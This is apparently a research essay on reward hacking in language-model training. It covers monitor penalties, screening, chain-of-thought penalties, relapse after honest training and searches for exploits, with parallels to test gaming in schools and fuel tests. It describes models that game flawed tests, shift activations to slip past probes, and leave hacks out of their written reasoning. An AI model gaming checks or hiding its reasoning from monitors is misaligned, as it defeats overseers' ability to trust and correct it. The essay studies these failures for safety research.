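In some runs, the model learned to return useless answers, neither honest attempts nor recognizable hacks, that earned little reward but didn't trigger the monitor. On problems where most attempts lose reward, such an answer can score highest in its group. This happened in 40% of runs with a double penalty that rose in proportion to the probe's score, so that even mildly suspicious programs lost some reward. Across the study, the model's answers collapsed in this or a similar way in 12 of 670 training runs. Wong and colleagues count these runs as failures, though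 a developer who looked only for hacks might have thought the penalty had worked.

The number of flags can be misleading. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the monitor flagged about 60% of attempts at the beginning and almost none by step 400. The gold evaluation found no hacking at any point in the run, so every flag was a false alarm. The activations had shifted until the probe stopped flagging honest programs, but someone watching only the flags would have thought that the penalty had cured a serious hacking problem.

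It is debatable whether this shift counts as concealment. The model had no hack to hide, and the shift made the probe more accurate on the programs in that run. But the shift might make the probe less likely to flag a real hack later.

### Dropping flagged attempts

Screening should create less pressure to evade a monitor, because it doesn't penalize flagged attempts. In the example at the start of this section, the penalty made the missed hack's advantage 2 higher than the flagged one's. Screening leaves the flagged hack out of training and gives the missed one an advantage of 0.71. Missed hacks still spread, but more slowly, and training doesn't discourage the flagged ones.

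The results for the probe fit this fairly well. Screening completely prevented the shift in activations, although some runs still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. For the judge, screening was no better than a penalty.

Wong and colleagues also tried screening with perfect labels, which removed every program labeled a hack from training. Four of the ten runs still ended in hacking, because the researchers counted a program as a hack only if it failed the real tests. Some programs replaced the test function and also solved the problem, so they stayed in training and earned the full reward.

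On problems that the model could solve, training could therefore reinforce the habit of replacing the test function. On harder problems, the same habit produced hacks. Screening removed these hacks from training but did not discourage the model from producing them, whereas a penalty would have.

Screening therefore has to cover behavior close to the hack as well as the hack itself. A monitor with many false alarms can do this by accident, since it flags anything that looks suspicious. The researchers chose such a monitor when they used screening again.

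### Medical advice and biographies

The researchers then applied what they had learned to their other two environments, in which the same model answered medical questions or wrote short biographies. They lowered the flagging threshold, replaced some hard tasks with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or a probe with screening. The table gives the percentage-point change in the hack rate compared with unmonitored training.

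| Environment and monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, probe | no reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical questions, judge | some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies, probe | no reduction | −9 |
| Biographies, judge | no reduction | −86.2 |

In both medical cases, the improved design reduced the model's agreement with patients' wrong guesses to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Each of the design changes contributed to this reduction, and performance fell by at most about one percentage point.

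The medical probe is a good example of why accuracy is the wrong target. At a cautious threshold, it caught 18% of hacks and flagged 10% of honest answers. At the threshold the researchers chose for the improved design, it caught 75% and flagged 48%. Its accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 62% to 61%, but the second version was far more useful. The higher false alarm rate is tolerable in screening because each false alarm only removes one honest answer out of many from training.

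The biography results are more mixed. The improved judge almost completely suppressed hacking, which the researchers defined as writing a very detailed biography that was mostly wrong. But a checker could confirm only 32% of the claims in the resulting biographies, compared with 23% before training and 49% when the model trained without the loophole.

Even after the improvements, the biography probe caught 68% of invented biographies in the test set but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking broke out. Hacks that emerge in training may differ from the examples developers collect beforehand, and this can make a monitor less reliable even before the model starts to evade it.

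Wong and colleagues studied one small model and loopholes they already knew about. They say that no method eliminated hacking without some loss of performance, and that monitoring is no substitute for careful design of the training environment. Their results still count against the view that penalties only teach concealment. In three of the four cases in the table, a better design reduced hacking to about the level of a model that never had the loophole, and the gold evaluation confirmed the reduction.

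### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

All of these monitors judged a model that had its chain of thought turned off. Reasoning models write down their plans before they act, so developers could penalize plans to cheat. According to Wong and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments, penalizing such reasoning can make it less revealing without stopping the hacking, and penalties from monitors that read only outputs may have the same effect.

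Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

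These figures have different denominators. The 61% is a relative fall and describes the model's vocabulary, not the number of hacks. The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of the hacks, not of all attempts. In the solutions themselves, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common over the run, also in relative terms.

Neither of the first two figures gives the number of hacks, so the table shows two possible cases. In the first, the number of hacks rose in line with the features in the solutions, so every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. In the second, the number of hacks that the model mentioned fell by 61%, so the total must have fallen too.

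| | Mentioned hacks | Unmentioned hacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 89 | 11 | 100 |
| End, if hacks rose by 26% | 80 | 46 | 126 |
| End, if mentioned hacks fell by 61% | 35 | 20 | 54 |

The second case would mean that the penalty cut hacking nearly in half, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in suspicious features. The first case fits better, but it would mean that mentioned hacks fell by only a tenth while the vocabulary fell by 61%. The model may have discussed its hacks more briefly or in different words. Unmentioned hacks quadrupled in the first case and rose by about three quarters in the second. For them to stay level, the total number of hacks would have had to fall by 69%.

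Google also did a similar run after hiding the thoughts, presumably from the grader, and the amount of wording related to hacking stayed roughly constant. The decline in the penalized run therefore probably came from the penalty rather than from training in general. But the penalized run was small and not part of any production model. About 64% of hacks still came with some mention at the end, so a monitor that read the reasoning would have lost only part of its value.

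Google concluded that it shouldn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. According to a passage of the report quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, it also avoids using the output of its monitors as a training signal, but does use their warnings to find and repair flawed training environments. This policy protects the monitors, but it also rules out the penalties and screening that worked in the medical environment.

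Anthropic made a similar mistake. By spring 2026, it had found that several misconfigurations in its production systems had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on a model's chain of thought. It tries hard to avoid this because it worries that such training teaches a model to hide its real reasoning. The discovery was one reason for the month-long freeze on changes to its training environments, during which it added technical safeguards against a repeat.

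Anthropic doesn't report measuring how accidentally training on its models' reasoning affected what they disclosed. It also doesn't say whether this training discouraged the models from mentioning hacks, and training on reasoning could in principle encourage openness instead. The episode shows how easily a company can apply this kind of pressure by accident, but it isn't evidence that the pressure causes concealment.

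Anthropic is still pursuing monitoring during training. In the summer of 2026, it built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape from its test environment. It then made a version for reinforcement learning, modified to avoid rewarding evasion. The company doesn't describe the modification.

### Silence without a penalty

A model may also leave a hack out of its reasoning for reasons unrelated to penalties. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* describes a model trained without a monitor penalty whose chain of thought still left out much of what it could explain about its grader when asked. Throughout training, judge models rated the model's answers to direct questions as showing more understanding than its chain of thought. The gap was largest for explanations of how an exploit worked, about a third of which were missing from the reasoning.

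Some of this gap probably arises because the questions asked for an explanation that the task didn't require. Programmers don't usually explain a familiar trick in a comment either. But the model's activations also contained signs of this understanding when the chain of thought didn't mention it, so the understanding wasn't simply a product of the questions.

If someone had penalized hacking in this run and then found a third of the model's understanding missing from its reasoning, they might easily have blamed the penalty. Evidence that a model learned to conceal its hacking requires a comparison with the same model before the penalty or with a similar run that had no penalty. Google had both comparisons. Its model already left 11.2% of hacks unmentioned at the start, so only the increase can be due to training.

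The unpenalized model's reasoning also became more candid about hacks. Beigi and colleagues found that, on a fixed set of hacks, the share of cases where the reasoning described the hack as a correct solution fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% by step 200. The share where it acknowledged that the output was wrong rose from 11% to 74%. A penalty on reasoning would discourage such admissions.

### Which penalties lead to which outcome

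What a penalty does depends mainly on what the monitor reads and how well its accuracy survives training.

| Intervention | Less hacking? | Undetected hacking? | Undisclosed hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty on outputs | No | Little need for it | Not tested |
| Strong penalty, monitor with predictable errors | In some runs | Yes | Not tested |
| Penalty from a monitor that stays accurate | Yes | Little | Not tested |
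| Screening with a probe | In some settings | Yes, hacks missed from the start | Not tested |
| Penalty on written reasoning | No sign of it | Not reported | Yes |

The last column is mostly empty because Wong and colleagues turned off their model's chain of thought. A penalty on outputs might reduce hacking but make the remaining hacks less likely to appear in the reasoning. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the coding runs with a model that reasons in writing, hide the reasoning from the monitor, and count the hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention, with and without the penalty.

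## What remains after a loophole is closed

A penalty is meant to discourage people from using a loophole, but it leaves the loophole open. Changing the measure can close it, so that the exploit no longer works. But people or models that have learned the exploit may still know how to use it, and may find the next one faster. Counting exploits after the change can't reveal this, so researchers have to test for it separately, for example by bringing back the old measure and timing how long the gaming takes to return.

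### New tests in American schools

American school districts typically use the same standardized test for several years and then replace it. In 1990, Linn, Graue and Sanders described how average scores fall when an unfamiliar test arrives, then climb again within a few years as schools get used to it. A chart that covers several tests shows a sawtooth pattern.

The drop suggests that earlier gains depended partly on the particular test, since one year's pupils are unlikely to be much worse at mathematics than the previous year's. The climb is harder to interpret because real improvement would look the same. To address this, Koretz and colleagues (1991) studied a district where scores had dropped after a change of test and then returned to their previous level. They gave its pupils the old test, and the pupils did worse on it than earlier pupils had done when it was the official test.

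So the schools had largely stopped preparing pupils for the old test once it no longer counted. They seem to have kept the ability to prepare pupils for whichever test came next. Each grade gets new pupils every year but keeps most of its teachers. The study doesn't show how quickly the teachers could have raised scores on the old test again, because the district never made it official a second time.

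### European fuel tests

Car fuel tests have a longer and more detailed record. Manufacturers in the European Union must measure each new model's carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory, and in 2009 the EU adopted binding limits on the average of these official figures. Emissions depend directly on how much fuel a car burns, so researchers can compare the official figure with drivers' fuel records. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, has made this comparison since 2012. It expresses the gap as a percentage of the official figure, so a car rated at 100 grams per kilometer that emits 120 grams on the road has a gap of 20%.

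*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined data from 15 sources on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The average gap between official and on-road emissions grew from 8% for cars from 2001 to 39% for cars from 2017, although the laboratory test stayed the same. Once the EU had limits, official emissions fell by about 3% a year instead of 1%, but much of this improvement did not occur on the road. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) found that German cars built in 2019 had official emissions 11.4% lower than those built in 2009, but emitted only 2.0% less on the road.

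Tietge and colleagues attribute most of the growth to manufacturers, who optimized their cars for the test and used loopholes in its rules. For example, manufacturers submit the figures that the laboratory uses to simulate the resistance a car meets on the road, and independent organizations measured higher resistance. One study estimated that this difference accounted for more than a third of the gap, and another estimated that tolerances and flexibility in the laboratory procedure accounted for more than half. New equipment such as air conditioning, which stays off during the test, explains less. The gap also tended to jump when a manufacturer launched a new generation of a model or a major redesign, which suggests that the cause was the cars and their tests rather than changes in how people drive.

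The gap stopped growing after 2015. Tietge and colleagues think several causes combined. Manufacturers may have used up most of the loopholes by then, they had met that year's limit early, and sales were shifting away from diesel cars, which had larger gaps.

In September 2017, the EU began replacing the old test with one closer to ordinary driving. Dornoff and colleagues measured the gap under the new test up to 2022. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) extended the analysis to 2024 in a report with the same title. The table shows the average gap for cars other than plug-in hybrids. The last column comes from fuel meters, which the EU has required in new cars since 2021, and the other columns come from records that German drivers uploaded to a website.

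| Year | Old test | New test, 2024 analysis | New test, 2026 analysis | New test, fuel meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7% | | | |
| 2011 | 24% | | | |
| 2016 | 37% | | | |
| 2018 | 33% | 8% | 8% | |
| 2021 | | 12% | 11% | 18% |
| 2022 | | 14% | 11–12% | 18% |
| 2023 | | | 12% | 19% |

In 2018, the gap between official and real emissions was much smaller under the new test, mainly because the new test gives figures about 21% higher on average than the old one. A car with an old figure of 100 grams and real emissions of 133 grams would get a new figure of about 121, and its gap would shrink from 33% to about 10% without any change to the car.

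It is fairly clear that the gap then began to grow again, but not by how much. In the 2024 analysis, it nearly doubled in four years, from 7.7% to 14.1%. The 2026 analysis used different factors to convert fuel into emissions and different rules for discarding implausible records. It found a smaller rise, followed by no further growth in 2024. The fuel meters also recorded a small increase. The gap they measured was larger to begin with, probably because they cover more company cars, whose drivers have less reason to save fuel.

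CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) quoted Peter Mock of the ICCT, who warned that the new test had loopholes of its own that could let the gap grow again. The later ICCT analyses measure the renewed growth but don't trace it to particular loopholes. Some of it could have other causes, such as the growing share of hybrids, which did better in the old laboratory test than on the road.

The gap did not grow faster under the new test, though we might expect it to if manufacturers' experience with the old one had helped them. Under the old test, the gap in German drivers' records grew by about 1.7 percentage points a year from 2001 to 2011, and by 2.6 points a year from 2011 to 2016. Under the new test, it grew by 1.6 points a year in the 2024 analysis and by about 0.8 in the 2026 analysis. This doesn't mean that the experience was lost, because the new test may be harder to exploit. The EU also never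 brought back the old test, so we can't see how quickly manufacturers would have returned to their old methods.

Plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that can be charged from a socket, have a far larger gap. Díaz and colleagues found that their emissions on the road were 265% above the official figure in 2021 and 401% above it, or about five times as high, in 2023. The official figure is based on an assumed share of distance driven on the battery, but drivers use the battery much less. The assumed share also rises with the car's electric range, so a manufacturer can lower the official figure by fitting a bigger battery, even if its customers never plug the car in. The average gap for 2021 to 2023 is 18% without plug-in hybrids and 47% with them. Between 2018 and 2023, official emissions from new cars with engines fell by 16%, while their real emissions fell by 1%.

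The EU is due to adjust the assumption about battery use in 2027, but the car industry wants the EU to scrap the new rules, according to the campaign group T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. Unlike a model in training, a company can lobby to keep a loophole it uses.

### Blocking two exploits out of three

Researchers can copy a model and train each copy with a different reward, a comparison that isn't possible with the history of the fuel test. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* describes such an experiment with a coding model that could pass flawed tests by using an object that always compares as equal, a configuration file or an early exit. At about step 180, when the hack rate had reached 40%, the researchers made several copies and continued training them without telling the model that the reward had changed.

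In three of the copies, the researchers blocked two exploits and left a different one open in each. After another 60 steps, the copy that could still use the always-equal object did so in 61% of attempts, compared with 54% for the copy left with the configuration file and 49% for the copy left with the early exit. The open exploit made up 85% to 91% of each copy's hacks, so their total hack rates were between about 54% and 72%. With all three exploits open, the hack rate leveled off near 65%, so blocking two of the three known exploits made little difference to the overall amount of hacking.

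This is displacement, as when Ecuadorian firms shifted their misreporting from revenue to costs, but it requires no planning. Programs that used a blocked exploit began to fail, so training discouraged them, while programs that used the open one still received the full reward. The copies also became better at explaining the open exploit 12 to 17 steps before they began using it more often, so they may have been learning something new about it rather than just choosing it more often.

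### A fast return after honest training

The researchers trained another copy with the gold evaluation as the reward, so training rewarded only programs that passed the complete tests. The hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. The share of programs that passed both the flawed and the complete tests recovered toward 49%. A developer who looked only at the model's behavior might have considered the problem solved.

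After 80 steps of this training, the researchers brought back the flawed tests. The hack rate took 22 steps to reach 25%, their threshold for sustained onset, compared with 164 steps the first time.

Part of the difference comes from a head start. At a hack rate of 3%, nearly four in ten groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one hack, so training had examples to reinforce immediately. The growth laws give a rough idea of how much this helped. In the original run, the hack rate took about 16 steps to rise from 25% to 40%. Based on that rise, going from 3% to 25% would take about 55 steps under the constant-speed law and about 93 under the square-root law.

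Hacking returned faster than either, so the earlier training seems to have left behind more than a few surviving hacks. However, the original speed in this estimate comes from only two points, and all the copies came from a single checkpoint that was already hacking. Some of the 3% may also have been genuine solutions with bugs that the flawed tests missed, in which case the head start was smaller.

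Beigi and colleagues also checked whether the copies could still explain the exploits, using the combined score that had forecast hacking in the original run. The score was 0.74 when they made the copies and stayed at about 0.73 while honest training nearly eliminated hacking. It was also 0.73 at the end for a copy trained with all three exploits blocked. Only random rewards removed the ability, lowering a copy's score to about 0.15, the level of an honest model, within 70 steps. Random rewards aren't a practical remedy, because they teach the model nothing about the task and may erode other abilities.

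It makes sense that honest training left this knowledge intact. Training changes the model according to what it does, and a correct program earns the full reward whether or not the model could also explain how to cheat. As hacks become rarer, training also has fewer of them to discourage. The knowledge isn't harmful in itself, since a model needs it to find flaws in someone else's tests. The steady score doesn't prove that this knowledge caused hacking to return quickly. To test that, researchers would have to take copies of the model that hack equally often but have different scores, bring back the flawed tests for all of them, and compare how quickly hacking returns.

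### Searching for exploits before training

If an exploit is hard to unlearn, developers have good reason to find it before the model does. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an attempt to do this for two large models. Many of the models' training tasks were to repair a bug in an open-source project whose developers had already published a fix. In some attempts, the model looked up the fix instead of working it out. For example, when asked to repair the testing tool pytest, it installed a newer version and read the corrected code.

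Xiaomi first removed later versions from the projects' histories, cleared files that might contain the solution and restricted network access. It then gave a "hack agent" examples from earlier experiments and had it search the training environments for remaining exploits. The agent found many that the company had not seen during training. Xiaomi kept fixing the exploits and rerunning the agent until the agent couldn't find a working exploit in any environment.

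Passing such a search shows that a particular agent, with a particular amount of effort, found nothing. If an agent makes 300 independent attempts to exploit an environment and all fail, we can be 95% confident that its chance of success per attempt is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. Xiaomi's training used about 25,000 attempts per step, so an exploit that worked in every environment would turn up about once every four steps even if only one attempt in 100,000 found it.

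An agent looking for flaws should find them more often than a model trying to repair a bug, as EleutherAI's tests with and without a request for exploits suggest. But the model in training keeps improving, so it may eventually find exploits that were too difficult for the agent. Xiaomi acknowledges that new shortcuts may appear, and it kept auditing attempts throughout the run.

Confirmed hacks occurred in fewer than 2% of attempts throughout the final run, but at that scale, 2% would be about 500 hacks per step. The figure excludes any hacks that the checks missed. The low rate also doesn't show how well the search worked, because Xiaomi used other safeguards. Its grader gave confirmed hacks zero reward, and the company had already trained the models on examples of recognizing and correcting such shortcuts. Measuring the search's effect would take a comparison run without it.

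### Restoring a checkpoint or changing the incentive

A developer who finds an exploit late in training can close the loophole and restart from an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This removes everything the model learned from the exploit if the checkpoint is early enough, but the model also loses anything useful it learned after that checkpoint.

Choosing a checkpoint to restart from can be hard. In the run by Beigi and colleagues, honest performance peaked near step 100, but the model had already used an exploit by step 40. A checkpoint from before step 40 would be safer but would lose more honest progress. To choose well, the developer has to search old rollouts for the first use of the exploit, and even the earliest checkpoint contains whatever the model learned about cheating in pretraining. Restarting also achieves little if the loophole stays open, since the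 model can learn the exploit again.

An institution has no earlier version to restore. When a school district changes its test or the EU changes its fuel test, most teachers and engineers stay in their jobs. They can read the new rules in advance, whereas the coding model could learn of a change only through its rewards. Some people leave, but others can pass on what they know, as consultants did when they helped American hospitals upcode. An institution can rarely make its staff forget an exploit, so it has to make the exploit useless.

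One way to do this is to base rewards on the better measure, as the complete tests did for the coding model. Dornoff and colleagues propose something similar for cars. If a manufacturer's gap grew beyond its average for 2021 and 2022, the EU would count more emissions against the manufacturer's limit. In their example, a manufacturer's gasoline cars have official emissions of 80 grams in 2027, which just meets its target, but its gap has grown from 12% to an estimated 18%:

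estimated real emissions = 80 × 1.18 = 94.4 grams

counted emissions = (94.4 + 3.8) / 1.12 = 87.7 grams

The extra 3.8 grams make up for excess emissions from cars sold four years earlier. The manufacturer would miss its target by 7.7 grams, so it would gain little from optimizing cars for the laboratory. EU law provides for such a correction from 2030, but Dornoff and colleagues argue that there will be enough data to start in 2027.

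The coding model's quick return to hacking is a reason to keep such a correction in place even after the gap closes. But manufacturers would then have an incentive to game the fuel meters too. They collect much of the meter data themselves, so the EU would need to check it against a source they don't control, such as drivers' own fuel records.
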